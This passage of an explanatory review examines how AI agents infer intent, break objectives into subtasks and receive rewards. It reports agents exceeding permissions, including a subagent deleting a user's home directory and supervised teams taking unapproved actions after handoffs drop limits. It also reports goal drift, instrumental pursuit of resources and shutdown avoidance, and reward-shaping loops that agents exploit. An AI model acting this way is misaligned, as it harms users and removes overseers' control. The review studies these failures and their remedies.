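Tulli and colleagues call a place a bottleneck if every route to the goal passes through it. Their system takes a set of possible models of what the user believes, finds the bottlenecks in each, and treats these as things the user may want. If one plan can include all the bottlenecks, the system uses that plan. It asks the user questions only when bottlenecks conflict or when it cannot reach one of them, and it orders the questions to minimize the expected number.

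On four-by-four grids, the system needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, 22% to 41% fewer than the 3.7 to 4.8 needed by a system that asked about every bottleneck. On eight-by-eight grids, it needed about 3.2, compared with 11.6 in three of the four environments, but part of its computation took more than five minutes. The users were simulated and always answered correctly, and each configuration had only three runs.

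New capabilities in an agent can create gaps in an instruction that was complete when a human carried it out. At the help desk, staff have always read a ticket before closing it, because they had no other way to close one. The head of support would therefore never think to ask for this, even when giving the job to an agent that can close tickets unread.

### Training a model to ask

Language models can suggest what a request might mean without anyone listing the possibilities first, so Pranav M R and colleagues trained one to ask useful questions in ordinary English. They started from very detailed descriptions of photographs. Other models split each description into details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model being trained, the open model Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what it asked.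 It then wrote a final description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of the hidden details included in that description.

This resembles an assistance game played in words, except that the simulated user follows fixed rules and does not try to teach the model. With one question allowed for each hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively. Training therefore improved the model's questions but barely changed how well it guessed.

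The model was worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, up to twice the number of hidden details, it stopped too early, and recovery fell by several points. It had not been trained to make this choice, since all its training used a fixed number of questions and nothing in the reward taught it when another one was worthwhile. The experiment therefore supports only the half of the ask-or-act calculation that concerns which question to ask.

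The researchers then tested both versions with 76 people over 456 rounds. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. With the trained model, participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per round and finished in 440 seconds, compared with 4.90 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained one. The trained model's images were also closer to the photographs. They improved on the image made from the participant's first prompt by 0.0160 on the researchers' similarity score, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained model.

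The trained model asked fewer questions, but people had no less to read, because its questions were about 21 words longer and a typical exchange ran to 267 words instead of 195. The study did not measure whether people liked the results more. Participants could see the target throughout, so they always knew the answer, but the head of support often will not.

### Finding the goal during a long job

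In programming, much of the questioning happens after the agent has produced something. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) turned 75 programming tasks with complete instructions into conversations. A simulated user opens with a vague request, looks through the agent's files, and adds or corrects requirements one at a time. The researchers based the user's manner on the most common kind of user in a large set of real coding sessions, a terse senior developer who cares about exact details. They kept the original tests for whether the agent solved the task.

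With complete instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 solved 48.0%. When the requirements came out gradually, they solved 26.7% and 24.7%. Both models predate Fable 5.2, so these scores are probably out of date, but the gap between the two conditions is more interesting.

To see where the loss occurred, the researchers had a model break each full goal into between 6 and 18 yes-or-no items. Another model scored the agent's plan and every later version of its code against those items. The best agents' plans already covered more than 80% of the goal. Coverage fell in the first version of the code, partly because the scoring model graded plans more leniently than code. It then rose as the user gave feedback and ended above 90% for GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6. Weaker agents did much worse. On one task, matching author records,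 GPT 5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100 and the plan from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 19.

The 80% figure is better evidence of inference than the final one, because by the end the simulated user has told the agent nearly everything. The 80% is high, but code gives an agent a lot to infer from. Existing functions, naming habits and neighbouring features narrow down what a developer probably wants, while an agent at a help desk has fewer such clues.

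Finding the goal also did not ensure that an agent met it. Sonnet 4.6 covered more than 90% of the goal items on average but solved only 18.8% of the tasks. The researchers labelled the causes of 287 failed runs. About a third of the labels were technical bugs, another third were requirements the agent had heard earlier but never implemented, and about 14% were misunderstandings and bad assumptions. These agents had more trouble retaining the user's intent over a long conversation than working it out.

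Some of the fall from 50% reflects how the simulated user behaves. About 12% of the labels were for requirements that this user never mentioned, which is a fault in the benchmark, not the agent. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.8's score rose from 22.7% to 29.3% with a more accommodating simulated user, which stated its requirements when asked.

### Instructions in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI takes a similar view of instructions in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use judgment in situations the instructions don't address. Models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and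 subject to human oversight. People's instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what they value.

The word "ordinarily" allows other evidence to count. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec headed "consider context carefully" explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. Suppose the head of support tells an agent to close every ticket older than a month, and the agent finds that twelve of them report a security hole. A model following the Spec has reason to think the head of support was not thinking of those twelve, much as the designer in the grid example was not thinking of lava.

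The Spec resembles inverse reward design only in part, because it is written in prose and leaves the model to judge how to weigh instructions against context. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version close in philosophy to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. This is a weakness here, because a model needs the most guidance when a clear instruction conflicts with strong contextual evidence. The Spec also describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

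### Objections to inferring intent

All of these methods depend on a model of how people express what they want, and that model can be wrong. Inverse reward design assumes that a designer's errors are random and independent, but real errors often have a common cause. Suppose an agent starts out thinking a manager is equally likely to want closures or solved problems. It assumes that a manager who wants closures always requests them, and that one who wants solved problems requests closures 10% of the time. After one weekly request for closures, it is 91% sure that the manager wants them. After a second, it is 99% sure and stops asking what the manager wants. But if half of the managers who want solved problems request closures every week, because closures are on the dashboard, the correct figure after both requests is 67%. In the earlier example, acting is then worth about 3.3 and asking is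 worth 9, so the agent should still ask.

A partial remedy is to assume that people are less reliable. In the 2016 simulations, robots did best when they expected the person to be somewhat noisy. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected perfection could not distinguish between preferences that lead to the same best route. Assuming more noise would make the help-desk agent slower to reach 99%, but it would not add a reading that the agent had never considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward.

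Users can also form preferences while the work is under way. In the 2016 game θ never changes, and in both SWE-Interact and the photograph study the answer exists before the first question. A user who has no preference yet can't give a truthful answer, and may give an arbitrary one that the agent then treats as final. Showing the user a draft works better in such cases, and many of the systems in Ram and colleagues' review do this. The calculation can treat a quick, disposable draft as a question, counting the effort of making the draft as the effort of asking. This helps little when the work is hard to undo, such as emailing a thousand customers.

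Users tire of questions, too. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists reducing the burden on users among the general problems that agent designers face. In the calculation, fatigue raises the penalty for each new question. If the penalty rises from 1 for the first question to 5 for the sixth, the threshold falls from 95% to 75%, so the system should ask the most valuable questions first. Pranav M R and colleagues tried to teach this ordering by training a second model with simulated users who could stop answering at any time. With impatient users, it did no better than the model they had trained on patient ones.

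D'Oro and colleagues prefer personalisation, in which the agent learns a user's preferences and so needs to ask fewer questions. This should work well for stable habits, such as the tone of a reply. But it has the same weakness as the dashboard example, because an agent that has misread a user for months will be confident and will rarely ask questions that would correct the mistake.

The hardest objection to answer within this framework is that a system may have several users. An assistance game has one person with one θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups with competing objectives only as an extension worth studying. OpenAI's Spec has a chain of command that settles some conflicts by rank, such as those between a user's request and a developer's rule. As Newsroom America summarises it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users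 direct the model's work subject to both.

Asking questions helps less when the head of support wants thorough replies and the finance director, who has equal authority over the agent, wants short ones. Even if the agent is certain what each of them wants, asking about their preferences won't remove the conflict. It can show both of them the drawbacks of each choice, but somebody at the company still has to decide whose preference to follow.

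## How an objective is broken into subtasks

Once the people in charge have settled what an objective means, the agent still has to break it into actions it can take. No single action in the ticket system will "solve customers' login problems", so the agent has to use the actions available, such as sending a reset link. Methods for breaking down an objective fall into three families, which differ mainly in whether the knowledge of how to split a task comes from people's rules, trial and error, or the text a language model learned from.

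### Task networks, learned subgoals and written plans

In hierarchical task network planning, which goes back to the 1970s, people write the rules for breaking a task into subtasks. The planner takes in a task, a description of the current situation and a library of these rules, called methods. Each method covers one kind of task under certain conditions and lists smaller tasks that accomplish it. The planner replaces each task with smaller ones, trying another method if it gets stuck, until it has a sequence of actions the system can carry out directly. A method for password tickets might be to send a reset link, confirm that the customer can log in, and close the ticket. A planner using this method cannot skip the confirmation, because a person put it there. It also cannot handle a complaint for which nobody wrote a method.

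In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a system learns much of how to divide a task through practice instead of taking it from a library. A standard building block is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh defined in 1999 as a way of behaving, plus the situations where it can start and a rule for when it ends. For a robot, "walk to the door" could be an option. Options let a system make a few large decisions instead of thousands of small ones, but a person or an algorithm has to decide which options the system should have.

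*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, 2022) describes Director, a Google system that learns its own subgoals. Director receives camera images and a task reward, which in the maze tests came only when a four-legged robot reached the end. From experience, it learns a model that predicts what will happen next. It also trains two controllers: a manager, which picks a new situation to bring about at fixed intervals, and a worker, which learns the movements that get there. Hafner could turn the manager's subgoals into pictures and inspect them. In the larger mazes, Director reliably reached the goal, but the two systems Hafner compared it with did not.

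In the standard design, Director's worker never receives the task reward. Its reward depends only on how closely the situation resembles the manager's subgoal, so it learns to pursue that subgoal whether or not it helps with the task. The objective influences the worker only through the manager, which is trained with rewards for both task success and exploration. A designer could also reward intermediate steps directly, but would then be choosing the subgoals again.

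A language model can plan without practice on the task or a library of methods. Given an objective in ordinary words and a list of tools, it writes a list of steps and revises them as results come back. The steps are text, so a user can read and edit them.

Several years of findings that language models plan badly are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems of eight standard kinds and checked every plan with a program. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner, and still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the meaningful names. But on problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 of 45, while the same conventional planner solved 31.

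Like METR's time horizons, these scores only measure how well a model finds steps to a given goal. An agent can also follow its plan exactly and still fail because the plan doesn't answer the request, so *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades plan quality, adherence to the plan and fulfilment of the goal separately. The graders are language models, and the one for plan quality was the least consistent from one run to the next, with an agreement score of 0.628, where 1 is perfect. An automated search for better grading instructions raised this to 0.814. More detailed criteria evidently make a grader more consistent, but it could still make the same mistakes about what a good plan is on every run.

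### When subtasks add up to the goal

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system must do, has an exact definition of a good breakdown. It comes from KAOS, a method that organises requirements as goals. Darimont and van Lamsweerde set out the conditions in the 1990s. Suppose a planner replaces a goal G with subgoals G₁ to Gₙ, relying on assumptions D about the world. The replacement is correct if:

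- the subgoals and assumptions together entail the goal, so that G holds in every situation where they all hold (G₁, …, Gₙ, D ⊨ G);
- they are consistent, so that they can all hold at once;
- no subgoal is superfluous, so that dropping any one of them breaks the entailment.

Consistency is a separate condition because contradictory statements logically entail everything. Without it, a self-contradictory plan would pass the entailment test for any goal.

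This test can't be applied to "Make our help desk better", because nobody has said which situations would satisfy that objective. Suppose the head of support narrows the objective to "every customer who reports a login failure can log in again within a day". The agent proposes two subgoals: send a reset link to the address on the account within an hour, and keep the reset page working for anyone who opens a link. It assumes that everyone who receives a link uses it within twelve hours.

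This plan omits a necessary assumption, that the email address on each account still reaches its owner. Some customers have changed their address since they signed up, so they can't log in even if the agent sends every link on time, the page works, and everyone who receives a link uses it. If 30 of the week's 200 password tickets come from these customers, the agent can achieve both subgoals and still fail 30 people. Once somebody writes the assumption down, the agent can test it by looking for bounced messages, and can add a subgoal for reaching those customers another way.

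The other conditions rule out inconsistent plans and superfluous subgoals. If an agent plans to keep every ticket open until the customer confirms, and also to close tickets after a day's silence, the two rules conflict when a customer doesn't reply for a day. Sending every customer a survey is a superfluous subgoal here, since customers can log in without it.

A plan can meet all three conditions and still serve a badly chosen goal, such as closing every ticket within a day.

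In *Language models are robotic planners*, Sharfuddin and Breaux applied goal modelling to plans for a simulated household robot. They gave OpenAI's models C++ code for a diagram in which a parent goal branches into subgoals. The robot must achieve every subgoal in an AND-refinement, but at least one in an OR-refinement. Each model completed the code for a new goal, and a program extracted the robot's steps from it. GPT-4 exactly matched a human-written plan on 14 of 20 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo on 15. Their average overlap with the human plans was about 94%.

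These were easy tests even for models of that generation. The researchers picked the 20 tasks from a set of 201 and made the goals more precise, so that "turn on light" became turning on the floor lamp in the home office. The worked example in the prompt was turning off that same lamp. Earlier work had reported overlaps of 31% to 34% on the full set, but Sharfuddin and Breaux warn against comparing the figures directly. The worked example in the prompt also included a label marking its refinement as complete. The model repeated the label in its answer for turning on the lamp, but the method had no step for checking whether the label was true.

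In *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026), a language model splits driving goals into conditions, merges duplicates and translates the remaining conditions into logic. The model then tries to determine which conditions are necessary by removing them, and which sets are sufficient by adding conditions one at a time. Logic software looks for contradictions with existing rules.

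The software can find a contradiction between two written rules. Sufficiency is harder to check because here it depends on the language model's judgement about ordinary sentences. For example, a model that doesn't account for dead email addresses will judge the reset-link plan sufficient. Rehan and colleagues tested their system on two driving scenarios as a proof of concept.

### The arithmetic of long plans

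A correct plan can still fail when the agent carries it out. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each succeeds 98% of the time regardless of the others, and a single failure ruins the result. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a plan can be before its chance of success falls to a chosen level. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing t steps is pᵗ, which falls to a level s at about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The chance of success drops below half at step 35 if each step is 98% reliable, at step 69 if it is 99% reliable, and at step 693 if it is 99.9% reliable. Going from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the length of job an agent can finish more than half the time, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

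Checking and repair change the result a great deal. The figures below are for the same 20-step plan, assuming that checks never reject good work and that the agent gets one retry when a check finds a fault.

| What the agent does | Chance that the whole plan succeeds | Average steps carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 67% | 20 |
| Checks perfectly at the end and can rerun everything | 89% | 26.6 |
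| Checks each step, catching half the errors | 81% | 20.2 |
| Checks each step, catching 90% of errors | 95% | 20.4 |
| Checks each step, catching every error | 99% | 20.4 |

Checking each step saves work because a fault means repeating one step instead of twenty. But the agent has to be able to undo the step, and it can't undo sending an email to a customer. The table is also based on the assumption that a second try is as likely to work as the first, but an agent that misread a ticket may well misread it again.

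An agent can also use agreement in place of a check. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, makes a fresh call to a language model for each move and keeps sampling until one answer leads the others by k votes. It throws away malformed answers, because these tend to come with other mistakes. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, the vote picks the right answer with probability

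1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If a single attempt at a step is correct 98% of the time, requiring an answer to lead by two votes raises the success rate to 99.96% for each step and 99% for a 20-step plan. For a plan of about a million steps, a lead of four votes gives a success rate of 83%, and a lead of five gives 99.6%. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models.

The researchers defined what counts as a step themselves, and they describe finding the best breakdown automatically as an open problem. In the puzzle, a program can also count votes by matching identical answers. Good replies to an angry customer would all differ, so a help-desk agent would need another way to decide which ones agree.

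Errors often make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a complete plan for a very simple job, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run fell below half within 15 turns. The researchers then changed the number of mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and models made more errors when their record contained more. Larger models had the same problem, while models that reason before answering largely avoided it. In a single turn, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, though these figures are over a year old.

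*LEAD* (2026) describes a similar decline on long puzzles whose individual steps are simple, and concludes that stable execution requires splitting up the task. MAKER's fresh calls help here because each runs without earlier calls' errors in its context. But a worker given only its own step also lacks the user's objective, which creates a different problem.

### Goal drift over long runs and handoffs

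Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by putting agents in charge of simulated investments and exposing them to messages that pushed a competing goal. All the agents they tested drifted to some extent. One cause was that agents increasingly copied patterns from their earlier actions as the record grew longer.

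Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The system prompt told each agent to maximise profit, while news and messages pressed it to favour low-emission companies. Their drift score is

0.5 − 0.5 × (money serving the goal − money serving the other goal) / total budget

An agent that invests its whole budget, with a fifth of it in the wrong stocks, scores 0.2. Over 30 steps, the scores of every model except the old GPT-4o-mini stayed at essentially zero.

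The newer models did worse when they took over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already let drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. An agent's good record on tasks it starts itself is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on tasks it takes over from another agent.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether a subtask could replace the objective. Agents had to cut emissions first, as a means to an end, and switch to pursuing profit once they passed a threshold. The newer models identified when to switch. In a harder version, they took over after GPT-4o-mini had worked through the emissions phase and ten more steps. Only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within another ten steps. The others could identify the current goal and put new money into profitable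 stocks, but they did not sell the environmental ones, although the instructions covered the whole budget. The results varied between settings, and a similar experiment in a simulated emergency room gave only preliminary support.

When one agent hands work to another, the goal is usually preserved better than the limits on it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *MasDrift* an incident from July 2026 in which a user asked Codex to clean up one project directory and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. To study such failures, they wrote 600 office tasks, 80 of them in customer support. Each task required the user's approval for some actions but still gave the agent the tools to take them. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter but not fax it without approval, even though it had a tool for faxing.

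Agents working alone took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 11.7% for teams in which a supervisor divided the work. The supervised teams also completed more tasks (97.1%, compared with about 86%), so they would look better if only completion were measured. The rate of unauthorised actions was 2.7% with one layer of supervision and 19.8% with three. However, more than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, and extra layers mostly gave agents more chances to break limits that were already missing.

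This loss can be hard to notice when the workers are strong models. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role in a supervised team, limits often went missing, but the workers held back anyway, and reserved actions occurred in 1.0% of tasks. The rate was 24.9% when Sol supervised the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano.

A handoff can mention a limit but make it sound optional. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer notes that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it. The handoff calls the approval a formality, and the next agent sends the document. The researchers produced handoffs under conditions likely to weaken such requirements, including repeated summarising, so their failure rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. Their repair experiment is more informative. They took the same 64 handoffs and restored the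 order to stop, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it and the permitted alternative, and the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

Agents leave out ordinary details too when they delegate. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a lead agent passed work to a coding agent, and in 29 of 292 builds it left out a field name that it knew and the code needed. Agents can also fail to pass information back to the agent in charge. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that could not open a World Bank page because the site bars robots. It didn't report this, so the agent in charge kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. These losses resemble the failures in SWE-Interact, where agents forgot requirements that the user had already stated.

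Xu and colleagues compared two remedies. The first checks every pending action against the user's original request, which a separate component stores outside the chain of agents. This reduced unauthorised actions for every combination of models they tried and lowered completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The second passes a set of permissions from agent to agent, and each agent can narrow but not widen it. This stopped unauthorised actions entirely, but agents narrowed the permissions so much that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required. Codex reinserts the goal in every round, following the same principle as the first, better remedy, but this only reminds the model of the goal and blocks nothing.

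### Subtasks that serve almost any objective

A subtask can also displace the objective because it is useful for almost any goal. More computing time, wider access to the company's systems or a larger budget would help an agent address login failures, but also help it with nearly any other task. Being switched off would stop it from doing any of them. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued from this, in 2008 and 2012, that capable systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, which is called instrumental convergence. In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved a version of it for simplified decision problems. They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The theorem describes optimal behaviour, and trained systems need not behave optimally.

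The KAOS conditions would rule out some of this. If the agent can repair the reset page with the access it has, getting administrator rights is unnecessary. But that test assumes a plan either guarantees a goal or doesn't. An agent that tries to make success as likely as possible can nearly always find a use for more access, since raising the probability of success from 98% to 99% is still an improvement.

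In a 2025 essay, the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell made a more hopeful argument. Someone who wants only to bake one chocolate cake has no reason to spare the oven or save the remaining eggs, but a restaurant cook baking the same cake does, because the kitchen has other dishes to make. An agent that treats its task as part of a larger job should likewise leave shared resources usable and avoid getting in the way of other subtasks, including ones it doesn't know about. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that an AI might treat all its goals this way, and so be easier to live with than one that wants something for its own sake.

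One objection is that this respect extends only as far as the larger job. The cook saves eggs for their own restaurant, not for the one across the street. Similarly, the subtasks of "close as many tickets as possible" could cooperate well and still leave 350 customers without help. The argument also gives an agent a reason to gather resources, not just spare them, since a cook who doesn't know what people will order has good reason to stock up on ingredients.

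The agent also has to know that its task is part of a larger job. Director's worker has no such information, and in the MasDrift experiments handoffs often removed the user's limits before the workers saw them. These cases don't quite contradict Wentworth and Lorell, who are describing an agent that does have this knowledge. But splitting a job into subtasks won't produce the restaurant cook's restraint unless each worker's handoff includes information about the restaurant. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is convincing about subtasks that share an objective, but much less so about people whose interests the objective leaves out.

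### Agents that set their own practice goals

Some agents set goals when nobody has given them an objective. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents at MIT alone on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents, called Eko, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The opening message was "Begin", and a file described Eko as curious and easily bored. Every hour, the software cleared the conversation and reset the island, keeping only the agent's notes and programs.

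The agents climbed to the highest point, spelled out names in cubes, bowled with the rock and tried to put a cube on each of eleven hilltops. Almost all of them discovered that throwing the rock hard produces new cubes, which are useful for building nearly anything there. They also set their own standards. One agent reviewed its record of 50 juggling cycles, realized the catches had been too quick to be real, cancelled the record and tried again under a stricter rule.

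Afterwards, the researchers gave each agent four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of 13 otherwise identical agents without notes.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No earlier experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
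| Throw a block onto the highest point without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

The underlying model had not changed, so the gains came from the notes. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by deleting parts of the notes. Without its entries on making cubes from the rock, one agent dropped from six towers to two on average, and its other scores did not change. Six agents had found that a block flies much higher when thrown in mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. When the researchers deleted that discovery from one agent's notes, its time to land a block on the highest point rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

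Notes could also do harm. One agent had written that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. The note was false, and the agent's towers got taller once the researchers deleted it. Another agent drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and never reached one during the later tests.

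The experiment is good evidence that practicing goals it sets for itself can help an agent with tasks people set later in the same world. It doesn't show whether an agent chooses practice goals well, because the comparison agents had no practice. A group that spent 30 hours on exercises chosen by the researchers might have done even better. The agents also didn't know what the later tasks would be, so whether an hour of bowling or drawing helped depended on what the researchers tested.

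## How an objective is turned into a numerical reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number for what the agent did, and the number that best reflects the objective is often available only when the task ends, such as 1 if the customer can log in and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is hard to learn from. Suppose a task takes 20 moves and only one of four possible moves is right each time. An agent that starts by choosing at random will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Until it does, every attempt scores 0, so training has nothing to reinforce.

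*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of this problem. A simulated cheetah-like robot earned 1,000 points for each lap between two markers. After 30 million steps and more than three days of computing, a standard learning algorithm still did no better than random movement.

Designers therefore often add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. It can change what the agent learns to do.

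### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Part of each circle earned a reward and the rest carried no penalty, so the agent could keep collecting rewards without reaching the goal.

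A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with four positions in a row and a goal after the fourth. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 to the reward for each move forward between positions. Moving forward now gives 2 and moving back gives −1, so an agent can gain 1 point each time it goes back and forth.

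Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add progress rewards without creating such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When an action a takes the agent from state s to state s', the designer adds this to the reward:

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less with each step of delay. At γ = 1, delay makes no difference. If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9, a move forward between positions earns an extra 3 and a move back loses 3. The table gives total scores from the first position with γ = 1. A loop is one step forward and one step back.

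| Route | Original reward | With 3 added for each move forward | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One loop, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten loops, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The naive bonus makes every extra loop worthwhile. Potential-based shaping adds 3 points during each loop and then subtracts them, so the agent still loses 2 points per loop, as it did without any bonus.

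The general proof takes one line. If an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, its added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All the terms between the first and last cancel. If all final states have a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The same holds for tasks that never end if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches 0 as T grows. Every policy (a rule for choosing actions) therefore gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the best policy does not change.

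The γ in the formula is easy to leave out. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a designer adds only the difference Φ(s') − Φ(s). Stepping forward from the first position adds 3 to the reward, and stepping back one step later subtracts 3, which is discounted to 2.7. Each loop therefore gains 0.3. With the correct formula, the step forward adds only 2.7, and the two steps cancel.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without knowing more about the environment, a designer cannot be sure that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, will leave the best policy the same.

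The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the original reward doesn't match the objective. If the help-desk agent earns 1 for each closed ticket, potentials that rise as tickets approach closure might help it learn faster, but the best policy would still be the one that closes the most tickets.

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning either, since that depends on the potentials. Klassen points out that the ideal potential of a state would be the total reward that the best policy could expect from there. A designer who knew that total would have little need to train the system, so in practice designers estimate it, for example from the distance left to the goal.

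### From a sentence to stages and rewards

A formal objective can supply some of these progress rewards automatically. Temporal logic is a language for conditions that unfold over time, with symbols for "eventually" (◇) and "always" (□). Take the instruction "collect the parcel, then deliver it, never entering the closed room". Let p mean that the robot is at the parcel, d that it is at the delivery address and c that it is in the closed room. The instruction becomes

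◇(p ∧ ◇d) ∧ □¬c

In words, the robot eventually reaches the parcel and after that eventually reaches the address, and it is never in the closed room.

Toro Icarte and colleagues represent objectives like this as reward machines. A reward machine has a finite set of stages, rules for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward for each move. People can write one directly, or software can translate it from other formal languages. This one covers the parcel, assuming that the robot picks it up on reaching it and that the address is outside the closed room:

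| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel | Robot reaches the parcel | Carrying | 0 |
| No parcel | Robot enters the closed room | Failed (end) | 0 |
| Carrying | Robot reaches the address | Delivered (end) | 1 |
| Carrying | Robot enters the closed room | Failed (end) | 0 |
| No parcel or carrying | Anything else | No change | 0 |

The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the address with the parcel and 0 for reaching it without the parcel. An ordinary reward function based only on the robot's position could not distinguish these cases, so the agent receives the current stage along with its position. The formula forbids the robot from ever entering the closed room, but the machine in the table stops checking for this after delivery. This difference matters if the robot keeps moving.

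To create intermediate rewards, Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small decision problem and calculate the value of each stage. With a discount factor of 0.9, "carrying" has a value of 1, because the next event could be a delivery, and "no parcel" has a value of 0.9. They use the negatives of these values as potentials and give both final stages a potential of 0. The agent then receives 0.09 for each step without the parcel, 0.1 for each step with it, and 2 for delivering it.

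The robot also receives 0.9 for entering the closed room straight away. This gives it no reason to break the rule, because the starting potential is −0.9, so the added rewards total 0.9 after discounting whether the robot delivers the parcel, breaks the rule or waits forever. Only delivery also earns the original reward of 1. The designer cannot remove the reward for entering the room by giving the failed stage a lower potential, because the theorem requires all final stages to have the same potential.

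In experiments, this automatic shaping helped ordinary learning on small grid maps but not on tasks with continuous movement. In one such set of tasks, where the agent had to touch coloured balls in a given order, shaping made every method worse.

The stages were more useful when the learning algorithm could use them directly. If a robot passes the delivery address without a parcel, the algorithm can work out the reward the robot would have received if it had been carrying one, and learn from that too. With this method, the cheetah robot completed about nine laps per attempt by the end of training.

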